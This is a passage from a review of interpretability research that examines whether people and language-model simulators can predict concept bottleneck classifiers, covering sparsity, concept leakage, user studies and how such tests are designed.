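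For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Wong and colleagues repeatedly built tasks as follows:

1. They picked five features at random from those with a weight of more than 5% of the largest weight for the class.
2. They ranked the test photographs by the probability that the model gave to the class.
3. They picked one photograph from between the 90th and 95th percentiles, one from between the 98th and 99th, and one from the top hundredth of a percent.
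4. They asked participants which of the three best matched the five pictures, without naming the class.

The correct answer was the photograph with the highest probability. Participants chose it in 63.0% of the tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% of those with the dense layer. Random guessing would be correct in 33.3% of tasks.

In some tasks, the photograph the model ranked highest didn't belong to the class. Participants using the sparse layer could still often identify that photograph, choosing it 57.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% when it did belong. With the dense layer, the figures were 30.6% and 44.0%.

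These percentages describe group decisions. Up to five people answered each task, and Wong and colleagues combined their answers in a vote weighted by confidence. Voting can make a group considerably more accurate than its members. For example, if five people vote independently, each is right half the time, and their errors are split evenly between the other two photographs, the group will be right about 62% of the time, with ties broken at random. The typical participant's accuracy may therefore have been well below 63%, though still above chance.

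The sparse layer used 39 features per class on average, so five of them were about an eighth of the total. A person learns much less about the dense layer from five random features out of its 2,048, even after excluding those with the smallest weights. Sparsity therefore helps someone who has time to look at only five features. But nobody in the study had to use all 39 or calculate a score, so the result doesn't show that people can simulate the whole sparse layer.

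The pictures also came from a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Features of such networks tend to produce more recognisable pictures than those of standard networks, so the benefit might be smaller with a standard network.

Wong and colleagues' result looks stronger than Ramaswamy and colleagues' largely because the two studies used different comparisons. The eight-concept group in the Ramaswamy study scored 40 points above chance, compared with 30 for the sparse layer in Wong and colleagues' study. The eight-concept group's 64.8% seems disappointing because people who looked at a few example photographs got 60.0%. Wong and colleagues had no example group. They compared the sparse layer with a dense layer explained with five of its many features, and that explanation was nearly useless.

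The tasks also required different judgements. A person matching photographs to pictures can go by overall resemblance, without deciding whether a particular object is present. Missing one feature may not matter if the other four point to the same photograph. In the ticking task, one wrong decision about the floor can change the answer.

The two studies also cover different ranges. Wong and colleagues reduced the number of features per class from 2,048 to about 39, while Ramaswamy and colleagues reduced a list of 32 concepts to eight. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from reducing the number to a few dozen, and further cuts mainly save time. Neither study tests this directly, and comparing their counts is risky because one used pictures and the other used named concepts.

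### When the explanation points out the concepts

An explanation can identify the concepts for people, so that they don't have to recognise them on their own. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ECO-Concept, a text classifier that finds 20 concepts during training without concept labels. A language model summarises what each concept seems to be about, and the explanation highlights the words related to it. Participants also saw how much each concept contributed to each class.

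Sun and colleagues ran a forward simulation test with 24 people and 20 texts from each of two datasets. One dataset consists of beer reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative, and the other of news articles on four topics. Participants first classified the texts without help. They then saw an explanation from ECO-Concept or one of three rival methods and predicted the model's output:

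| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

ECO-Concept's gains of 17.5 and 15.9 points are large, but its lead over its closest rival is small. Three people answered each question, giving 60 answers per method and dataset. On the beer reviews, ECO-Concept had 59 correct answers (98.3%) and Cockatiel had 58 (96.7%). On the news articles, ECO-Concept led by two answers. ECO-Concept didn't make people noticeably more confident. Their average confidence rating went from 4.52 without an explanation to 4.45 with one for beer, and from 4.44 to 4.55 for news.

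Sun and colleagues chose texts on which every model was right between 80% and 90% of the time. Someone who knew all the true labels could therefore score 80% to 90% without understanding the model. The 86.7% on the news articles falls within this range, so better reading of the articles could explain it. It can't explain the 98.3% on the beer reviews. The model misclassified at least two of the 20 reviews, so participants who simply gave the true labels would have got at least six of the 60 answers wrong. They got only one wrong, so they must have used the explanations to predict most of the model's errors.

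Participants may have predicted the model's output by reading off the answer. If the bars for "positive" are longer than the bars for "negative", a person can predict the output without understanding any of the concepts. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) withholds the model's classification in its forward simulation test because participants could otherwise copy it. Its argument that good predictions require some understanding of the model assumes a task in which prior knowledge doesn't help. Prior knowledge could help with beer reviews, since most people can tell whether a review is favourable.

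Other designs make copying harder or remove the input. In *CRAFT* (2022), participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and concept explanations, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. To do well, they had to learn something from the first five that applied to the others. *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022) withheld the photographs during the test and asked people which of two bird classes the model had predicted, given only an explanation. This prevents people from recognising the bird, but they also never have to find a concept in a photograph.

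Sun and colleagues always showed people explanations from models with 20 concepts, so their study did not test whether a shorter list is easier to use. They varied the number of concepts from 10 to 50 only in computational tests. Accuracy hardly changed, but with more than 20 concepts, a larger share were redundant or had no clear meaning.

### Recognising concepts without predicting the output

Several newer studies test only whether people can understand the concepts. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people looked for the odd one out among images that were supposed to share a concept, and tried to name concepts from examples. In *FaCT* (2025), participants rated 46 collections of images from 1 to 5 for how well each matched a single understandable concept. These are useful preliminary tests, because a person who can't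 tell what a concept is has little chance of finding it in a new photograph. But a person could name every concept correctly and still mispredict the model's output, which also depends on how the concepts are weighted.

Bogani and colleagues' decision-support experiments suggest that recognition depends on the type of concept. Participants could correct the model's six concepts for each item. For sparrows, with concepts such as "striped chest", they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For emails, with concepts such as "time pressure", they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. People were therefore better at singling out the model's errors when the concepts were visible features of a bird. These figures probably understate what people noticed, because about a third of participants in each experiment never changed anything.

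Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, studied how people react when the concepts are wrong. They showed 50 people 30 images each, along with the concepts a model had used and how much each one counted for or against its classification. Participants rated how likely the model was to be right. The average rating, which Panousis and Marcos call trust, correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with concept precision, the share of the concepts a model treats as present that human annotators also marked as present. The correlation with sparsity was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.63, p = 0.09).

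This is some evidence that a short list of wrong concepts doesn't make people trust a model. However, the correlations are between averages for whole models, and the p-values correspond to only about eight models, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of sparsity. It also measured trust rather than simulatability, since participants judged whether the model was right and never had to say which class it had chosen.

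## When a concept score does not mean what its name says

Wrong concepts can make a model impossible to predict from a photograph, even when its formula is very short. Suppose a made-up bird classifier outputs "tern" whenever this score is positive:

tern score = −0.5 + 1.0 × (red bill)

Most of the red-billed birds in the training photographs were flying over the sea, so the concept predictor learned to give a high "red bill" score to any bird above water. It gives a red-billed tern on a roof a score of 0.1, which brings the model's total to −0.4, and the model outputs "not tern". A person who sees the red bill gets a total of 0.5 and predicts "tern".

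People also make recognition errors, which spoiled about a third of the predictions in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. A shorter formula wouldn't help, since this one has only one term. The problem is easy to miss because the score agrees with the bill in every photograph of a tern over the sea.

### Extra information in graded scores

A score can be nearly always right about its concept and still mislead a person. Take another made-up formula:

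living-room score = −2 + 16 × (sofa)

In this example of leakage, the concept predictor correctly gives low scores to rooms without a sofa, but the scores differ by room type. It gives 0.05 to kitchens and 0.20 to living rooms, because a living room without a sofa still resembles the training photographs that had one. The totals are −1.2 for the kitchen and 1.2 for the living room, so the model classifies both correctly. A person who sees no sofa scores it 0, gets −2 for both rooms and mispredicts the model's output for the living room.

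An l1 penalty discourages the trick to some extent, because it penalizes a weight of 16 heavily. The penalty is much smaller if the concept scores are passed as logits. The logits of 0.05 and 0.20 are −2.9 and −1.4, so a weight of 1.5 separates the two rooms about as well.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with concepts that were useless for the task. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a concept predictor on "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, which were equally common, so a classifier given the true concept values could only guess. A neural network given the predicted scores was right 69% of the time.

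The scores worked because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours (or fives) and everything else, and that distance reflects the image's general shape. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone can tell odd from even 86% of the time.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In task leakage, a concept's score has more mutual information with the class than the concept's true value does. In inter-concept leakage, the score has more mutual information with some other concept than the true value does. For example, a "sofa" score might rise whenever there is a coffee table, even in rooms without a sofa.

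Neither form lowers accuracy, which makes leakage hard to detect. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

### Training both parts together

How much a model leaks depends partly on how its builder trains it. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

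- In independent training, the concept predictor learns from concept labels and the concept classifier learns from the true concept values.
- In sequential training, the concept classifier learns from the finished predictor's scores instead.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once, and the loss is the class loss plus a weighted concept loss.

Joint training directly rewards leakage. Suppose the weight on the concept loss is 0.01. Raising the sofa score from 0.05 to 0.20 in a living room without a sofa increases the concept loss by 0.17, which adds only 0.0017 to the total loss. But with the living-room formula above, the same change reduces the class loss by 1.2.

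Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used 0.01 for their bird models. They also trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and tried giving each model just one of the ten available concepts. The table shows the typical error in the predicted grade (the root mean square error):

| Training | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
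|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values, no concept predictor | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, any single concept did almost as well as all ten. Its score must therefore contain much of the network's information about the severity of the arthritis. The one-term formula is easy for a person to apply, but someone who read the concept correctly from the X-ray would often get a different grade from the model's.

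Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing from the list. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task with three independent yes/no properties, in which the class was "yes" if at least two of them were true. They gave the model names for only two. When those two agree, which is half the time, they determine the class. Otherwise the class depends on the third property and the model can only guess, so the best possible accuracy from the two named properties is 75%. A jointly trained model got more than 90% right, because its two scores also carried information about the third property. Mahinpei and colleagues then added a spare, unnamed score to capture the missing property, but it didn't do so reliably.

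### Concepts chosen at random

If leaked information is enough to classify images, the names of the concepts shouldn't matter much. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts. Each one was true for images in which a random weighted sum of the pixels fell below a random threshold. The task was to tell odd from even among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes/no values | Accuracy with graded scores |
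|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given all the pixels reached 99%. Yes/no values leak less than graded scores, but they still leak because many arbitrary splits together narrow down the kind of image.

Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose a network has d features and each of k concepts is a random weighted sum of them. A dense linear classifier over the concepts can approximate any linear classifier over the features, with expected squared error at most a constant times (1 − k/d). Once k reaches d, the error is zero, because the classifier can undo the random mixing. The bird network in their experiments has 512 features, so a linear classifier over 512 meaningless concepts can match any linear classifier over those features.

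A sparse classifier can't undo the mixing as easily, so Srivastava and colleagues recommend a limit of five weights per class. The limit works fairly well on ImageNet, where random concepts reached 41.49% accuracy and the label-free model's named concepts reached 60.30%. It fails on birds, where random concepts scored 68.91%, about 15 points more than the label-free model. The underlying network had already learned the same 200 species, so almost any mixture of its features probably carries some information about the species. High accuracy with five weights per class is therefore weak evidence that the concepts match their names.

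Even a stricter limit can fail because of how a builder labels the concepts. When De Santis and colleagues gave VLG-CBM random phrases such as "bird pizza" as concepts, the model needed only one or two of them per decision to stay near black-box accuracy. VLG-CBM's object detector looks for a concept only in photographs of the classes the concept belongs to. If "bird pizza" belongs to one species, every positive label comes from that species, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning to recognize the species.

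When De Santis and colleagues ran the detector on every photograph for every concept, accuracy fell substantially, and the real concepts did only slightly better than the random ones. Doing this for ImageNet would take about 300 days on one graphics processor. In their own model, real concepts clearly beat random words at three to five concepts per decision, but the advantage disappeared at ten or more. They conclude that limiting the number of concepts per decision reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

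*Concept Flow Models* (2026) proposes a structural barrier, a tree in which each branching point has its own concepts. With random concepts on CIFAR-10, the tree reached 75% accuracy, which was lower than an ordinary concept bottleneck model reached with the same number of concepts. A sparsity penalty also reduced the ordinary model's accuracy with random concepts, but it can't stop one class from using concepts meant for another.

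### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the concept classifier. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concept labels carried no information about the class. Accuracy was high with graded scores but fell to about 50%, where it should be, with rounded ones. Rounding also lets a person reproduce the model's inputs exactly by answering yes or no. However, the model then treats a barely detected bed and an obvious one the same way, and loses any accuracy that came from the difference.

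Another option is independent training, in which the concept classifier learns only from true concept values, so it never learns to use the pattern in the scores. Sequential training isn't enough, since Mahinpei and colleagues used it in the experiment with the missing fours and fives. On the X-rays, independent training raised the error only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44, when all ten concepts were available. But it didn't correct which parts of an image the scores depend on. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that influenced each bird concept. With both joint and independent training, "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and "leg color" didn't depend on the leg. They add that such heat maps may not be suited to this kind of model.

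Independent training reduces performance more when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of concepts in bird models and found that a short list hurt performance more in models that restrict task leakage, such as independently trained ones. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list of concepts leaves out "scales". Since real lists are usually incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign and even necessary, as long as the model's output still improves when a user corrects its concepts.

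Critics object that a user of a leaky model can't fully reconstruct its reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that an incomplete list of concepts causes the same problem in models without leakage. This reply fails for simulatability, because if the class depends only on yes/no concepts, anyone who gets those concepts right can work out the output, however incomplete the list is. Leaving out "scales" lowers such a model's accuracy without making its output harder to predict.

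A score can predict its concept and still carry other information, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. To discourage this during training, they add a loss term that pushes each score to keep only the information relevant to its own concept.

It is hard to check whether any of these remedies has worked. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar class and concept accuracy but different amounts of leakage, so the usual accuracy scores don't reveal the difference. Direct measures of leakage can mislead too. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model with by far the lowest task leakage of the four compared (0.0017, against 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model) predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. *Hoeffding Concept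 Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) notes that reducing leakage is much harder without human concept labels, which most recent models lack.

### Accurate models with mostly wrong concepts

Where human labels exist, researchers can check whether a model's active concepts are present in the photograph. Panousis and Marcos did this for bird models with 312 concepts and an on/off switch for each concept in each photograph. Some models took their concept scores from CLIP, and others from a predictor trained on the human labels. Sparsity here is the share of concepts that are switched off, so a sparsity of 0.837 leaves about 51 of the 312 concepts active per photograph.

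| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Active concepts | Concept precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP scores, most accurate version | 83.2% | 0.837 | about 51 | 0.153 |
| CLIP scores, sparser version | 76.4% | 0.956 | about 14 | 0.182 |
| Scores learned from human labels | 77.5% | 0.966 | about 11 | 0.538 |

The most accurate model gets only about eight of its 51 active concepts right. Choosing 51 concepts at random would get about five right, since annotators marked roughly a tenth of the concepts as present in a typical photograph. A person could still add up the contributions from the model's list, but someone who had only the photograph would disagree with most of that list.

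The model's accuracy probably comes from its switches. CLIP's concept scores distinguished present concepts from absent ones barely better than chance, and when Panousis and Marcos kept only the 64 highest CLIP scores for each photograph, accuracy was only 50.6%. The switches, however, depend on CLIP's full description of the image, so the pattern of which concepts are on can carry information about the species.

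The last two rows of the table show that the trade-off Panousis and Marcos describe between accuracy and correct concepts isn't fixed. Those models use the same kind of switch and have similar accuracy and sparsity, yet the one with human labels has three times the precision. The trade-off is clearer within a single standard concept bottleneck model, where raising the score at which a concept counts as present from 0.1 to 0.5 increased precision from 0.35 to 0.65 but reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 61.7%.

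The precision figures are uncertain because some of the concepts counted as wrong may be right. De Santis and colleagues note that one non-expert labelled each attribute in the bird dataset, and that some distinctions, such as "red belly" and "rufous belly", are subjective.

To combine the three measures, Panousis and Marcos propose a score called *Clarity*, their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

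The smallest component dominates a harmonic mean. The most accurate model gets 3/(1/0.837 + 1/0.153 + 1/0.832), or about 0.34 (the published table has 0.33), and the model with human labels gets 0.72. Their ordinary averages are much closer, at 0.61 and 0.76.

In the trust study with 50 participants, Clarity had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings, compared with 0.94 for precision alone. With only eight models (800 explanations of 100 photographs), a 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.97 runs from about 0.86 to above 0.99, so the study can't show that Clarity predicts the ratings better than precision does. Leaving sparsity out of the formula gave about the same correlation.

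The eight models also fall into two groups. Those trained on human labels had an average Clarity of 0.56 and an average trust rating of 0.79, on a scale from −2 to 2. Those with CLIP scores averaged 0.25 for Clarity and −0.03 for trust. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the difference between these two groups.

Participants' trust didn't rise with model accuracy. The correlation between the two was −0.47, though with eight models this could easily be due to chance. Participants judged only whether the model was right, so their ratings don't show whether they could have predicted its output.

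### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that a network can recognise toilets at least as easily as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that this is often false. They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from a standard network's features, and compared them with networks trained on the classes. They measured average precision, which is higher when a model ranks images with the concept or class above images without it, and adjusted it for how common each one is. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

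Ramaswamy and colleagues picked ten scenes at random, and every one had at least one important concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. In one set of explanations, "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five most important concepts all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). The same was true of "kitchen", which scored 33.9%, while "refrigerator" scored 8.8%.

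If a network is better at recognising bathrooms than bathtubs, its "bathtub" score may depend partly on the rest of the bathroom. A person would then mispredict the model whenever a bathtub appeared somewhere unusual, such as a garden. The comparison exaggerates the gap, though, because the scene network learned its classes from more than a million photographs, while the concept classifiers had far fewer labelled examples and couldn't adjust the underlying features. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which would shorten many concept lists but might remove concepts that people find natural.

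### The same name learned from different photographs

The meaning of a concept name inside a network also depends on which labelled photographs the researcher uses. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed this with ADE20k and Pascal, the two sets of object-labelled photographs that produced the differing formulas for "bedroom" and "hockey arena". The formula for "corn field" gave weight to "dog" only with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

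The same thing happened when they named individual units inside the network. They labelled 123 units with each set of photographs, and 60 received very different names. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

They also used each set to find the direction in the network's features that best separates images with a concept from images without it. For 32 fairly common concepts, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Each direction usually detected its concept well in the set of photographs it came from. Very different directions can sometimes rank the same images in a similar order, so the two might still agree about a given photograph. But a builder who relies on one of them has no guarantee that "bag" will mean the same thing in photographs from another source. Ramaswamy and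 colleagues advise choosing labelled photographs that resemble the model's training data, though few large sets with concept labels exist.

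## Separating what an explanation adds from what the predictor already knows

A person can mispredict a model because its concept scores don't match their names, but they can also predict it correctly without understanding it, because they know the right answers. Suppose a classifier separates bedrooms from other rooms and is right about 90% of photographs. Someone who has never seen its formula but classifies 95% of the photographs correctly will match its output on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of them, if their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If a study gave this person the formula and they scored 86%, that would be no evidence that the formula helped.

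To separate what an explanation adds from what people already know, researchers measure how well people predict the model's output with and without the explanation, and count only the difference. They also include many inputs that the model gets wrong, so that people can't predict its output well just by giving the correct label. Suppose there are two possible labels and the model misclassifies half of the test photographs. Someone who labels 95% of photographs correctly, and uses those labels as predictions, would match the model's output on 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 50% of them, the same as guessing at random.

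They also withhold the explanation during the test if it gives away the answer, as the bar charts in the study by Sun and colleagues may have done. Participants first study explained examples, then predict the outputs for new inputs without the explanations. A list of what each concept contributed to the output for the test photograph would reveal that output, but a fixed concept formula can stay on the screen because it is the same for every photograph and doesn't reveal the output until someone fills in the concepts.

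The size of the gain depends on how researchers calculate it. Hase and Bansal subtract accuracy without the explanation from accuracy with it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, divide one by the other. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the difference by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

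Suppose one explanation raises accuracy from 50% to 60% and another raises it from 80% to 88%. The first is better by subtraction (10 points against 8) and by division (1.2 against 1.1). The second is better by the normalised measure, because it removes 40% of the remaining errors while the first removes 20%.

### Prediction before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal combined all three precautions in their 2020 experiment. They reported that no earlier study had compared the same examples with and without explanations. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions about two kinds of classifier. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The main networks for these tasks were right 81% and 83% of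 the time, respectively.

The forward simulation test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They went back to the first 16 inputs, which now came with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the output for a changed version of each input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Half of the changes left the output unchanged.

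Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a five-term linear formula to the model's behaviour around one input. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output will very probably stay the same. Prototype is a separate network that shows the known case most similar to the input. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends in a different output. Composite combines the other four.

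The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The first two columns of figures and the last two divide the same answers in different ways:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Facts about people | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
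| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Accuracy before explanations* | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

Of these gains, only LIME's 11.3 points on facts about people and Prototype's 9.5 points in counterfactual tests are statistically significant. Even these are weak evidence, because about one of the 20 comparisons would reach significance by chance, and neither result (p = 0.014 and p = 0.032) would be significant after correcting for the ten comparisons in its half of the table. Only about four people took the tests for each combination of method and dataset, so the margins of error are 8 to 13 points either way, and some of the other methods may well have helped by a moderate amount.

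Of the five methods, LIME is the closest to a short concept formula, though it produces a new formula for every input. Its terms seem to have been useful when they were facts about a person and nearly useless when they were single words. It failed on the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model classed as positive. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 each and a constant of 0.91, so a person who applied the formula correctly would have predicted that the output would stay positive after a few words changed. But when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" became "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", the output switched to negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

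Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. LIME and Composite got the highest ratings on both datasets, yet Composite improved predictions about people by only 0.3 points. For film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimate that an increase in rating from 4 to 5 is associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings may be unrelated to usefulness. This is a reason to be cautious about the preference for 16 concepts in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study.

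### Separate groups and a sham explanation

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations. But everyone did the round without explanations first, and participants in the forward test had studied the same 16 examples twice by the end of the second. Colin and colleagues object that with this fixed order, gains from practice can be mistaken for an effect of the explanation. They assigned each of their 1,150 online participants to a single condition. One group saw no explanations, and another saw heat maps that were unrelated to the model and marked only the parts of an image likely to catch the eye. These sham explanations test whether people do better merely because they have something extra to look at.

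The real explanations were heat maps of the regions that influenced the model, made by six different methods. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heat maps, and did this three times. They could look back at the examples. Hase and Bansal had not allowed this, though some of their participants had wanted to.

The heat maps helped in two of the three tasks. One model distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow. In the last round, people who had seen the best heat maps predicted 84.1% of its outputs, compared with 62.9% for people with no explanation and 61.4% for people with the sham one. Gains were smaller for a model that distinguished two families of leaves. None of the six methods helped with a model that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

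Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps fail on the foxes because they show which part of the image the model uses but not which feature of that part matters. A highlighted ear could matter for its shape, size or colour. A concept name such as "pointed ear" would identify the shape as the relevant feature, though this experiment tested only heat maps.

### Replacing the person with a language model

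Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one explanation method on one task with human participants at about $50, which becomes expensive over hundreds of comparisons. In *automated simulatability*, a language model replaces the person as the predictor, or simulator. The main experiment in *ConSim* used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, and about 24,000 prompts cost roughly $7.

The models being explained were text classifiers, which did such things as guess a person's occupation from a short biography. None had a concept bottleneck. Their concepts were directions in the activations of a late layer, found automatically, and each appeared in the prompt as the five words that activated it most. One, for example, was "attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel". A test has three stages:

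1. The simulator reads a description of the task, the names of the classes and, in some versions, the concepts that matter for each class. Signs from "−−" to "++" show how strongly each concept counts against or for the class.
2. It reads 20 texts with the classifier's outputs. Some versions add the concepts that contributed to each output.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, without any explanation of them.

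The classifier is right on half of the 40 texts and wrong on the other half. Matching prompts without concepts serve as the baseline. Another set of prompts replaces the class names with neutral labels, so "surgeon" becomes "Class_0". The simulator then has to work out what Class_0 means from the examples and concepts, because it can't answer just by deciding for itself that a biography describes a surgeon.

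Scores from different datasets or classifiers aren't comparable, so the ranking counts how often one method beats another under identical conditions:

| Rank | Source of the concepts | How it finds them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | breaks activations into parts that can add up but never cancel |
| 2= | Sparse autoencoder | rebuilds activations from a long list of components, few of them active at once |
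| 2= | Independent component analysis (ICA) | looks for statistically independent components |
| 4 | Single neurons | treats every neuron as a concept |
| 5 | No explanation | – |
| 6 | Principal component analysis (PCA) | packs as much variation as possible into few directions |
| 7 | Singular value decomposition (SVD) | does the same without centring the data first |

NMF also came first when two Gemini models replaced GPT-4o-mini in a smaller set of tests. The two lowest-ranked methods did worse than giving no explanation, so a list of concepts can hinder the predictor. Methods with better simulatability tended to have higher fidelity and lower complexity. This fits the idea that simple explanations are easier to use, but it is a correlation across a handful of methods, and some of the complexity measures captured how similar the concepts were, not how many there were.

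A ranking of wins also doesn't show how large the differences are. GPT-4o-mini did about as well without explanations as with them when the class names were visible, and it improved clearly only when the names were hidden.

### What the simulators already knew

In 2026, Poché and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *ConSim*, repeated the experiment with other classifiers, more datasets and four smaller language models as simulators. The methods ranked in broadly the same order. Sparse autoencoders, ICA and a variant of NMF beat the no-explanation baseline, while PCA and SVD stayed near the bottom. But the researchers also found two ways a simulator could score well without learning about the classifier.

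The simplest prompt contained only the task description and the class names, with no concepts or examples of the classifier's outputs. The simulator still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so always giving the true label would have scored 0.5. A simulator that matched every correct output would also have to match 40% of the errors to reach 0.7 (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7).

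The likely reason is that the predictor and the model make some of the same mistakes. A biography of a surgeon who mostly teaches could mislead both, and a text with the wrong label in the dataset would count as an error for both. Balancing the test items therefore stops a predictor from scoring well by knowing the right answers, but it can still score well by making the same mistakes as the model. The comparison with a baseline is still needed, because without it a score of 0.7 would look like good evidence for whatever explanation was in the prompt.

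Explanations had little effect on scores when the class names were visible. With three of the four simulators, concepts generally added one to three points, and highlighted words or written justifications added less or nothing. With Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four, every kind of explanation lowered the average score. On a set of film reviews, simulators given only the class names, or the names and the main concepts, matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time but agreed with the classifier close to 50% of the time, because they judged the reviews for themselves. Telling a simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered its score.

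The quality of the concepts hardly mattered either. In one test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, the leading sparse-autoencoder concept for "dentist" included the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while SVD gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a sign that someone was not a dentist. Both methods averaged 0.712. Either the better concepts added no information the simulator needed, or the simulator didn't use them, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions with similar classes such as "anger" and "annoyance", where the simulators did worse on their own.

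Hiding the class names made the other shortcut possible. Poché and colleagues added a baseline in which each class has a single concept, its own name. For example, the explanation might link the hidden label Class_0 to "surgeon". This reveals nothing about how the classifier decides, but it lets the simulator classify the texts itself again. The baseline scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than sparse autoencoders, the best real method. With class names visible, it had gained only 0.002.

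Sparse autoencoders therefore beat no explanation by about 0.116, and all of that gain could have come from decoding the labels. A concept described as "Dentistry, teeth" reveals the class almost as surely as the word "dentist". Replacing the class names in the explanations wouldn't solve this, since synonyms and related words would still reveal the classes.

The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues had a similar weakness in principle, because people can identify the bedroom among the lettered scenes if its formula has a large weight for "bed". The study largely avoided this problem by scoring the concept groups on the boxes they ticked.

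Poché and colleagues make several recommendations:

- Test mainly on inputs that the model gets wrong, since these reveal what is peculiar to it.
- Include a baseline that leaks the class names whenever the real names are hidden.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test with enough samples for stable estimates, and report the size of the effects as well as their significance.
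- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model can't easily solve from what it already knows.

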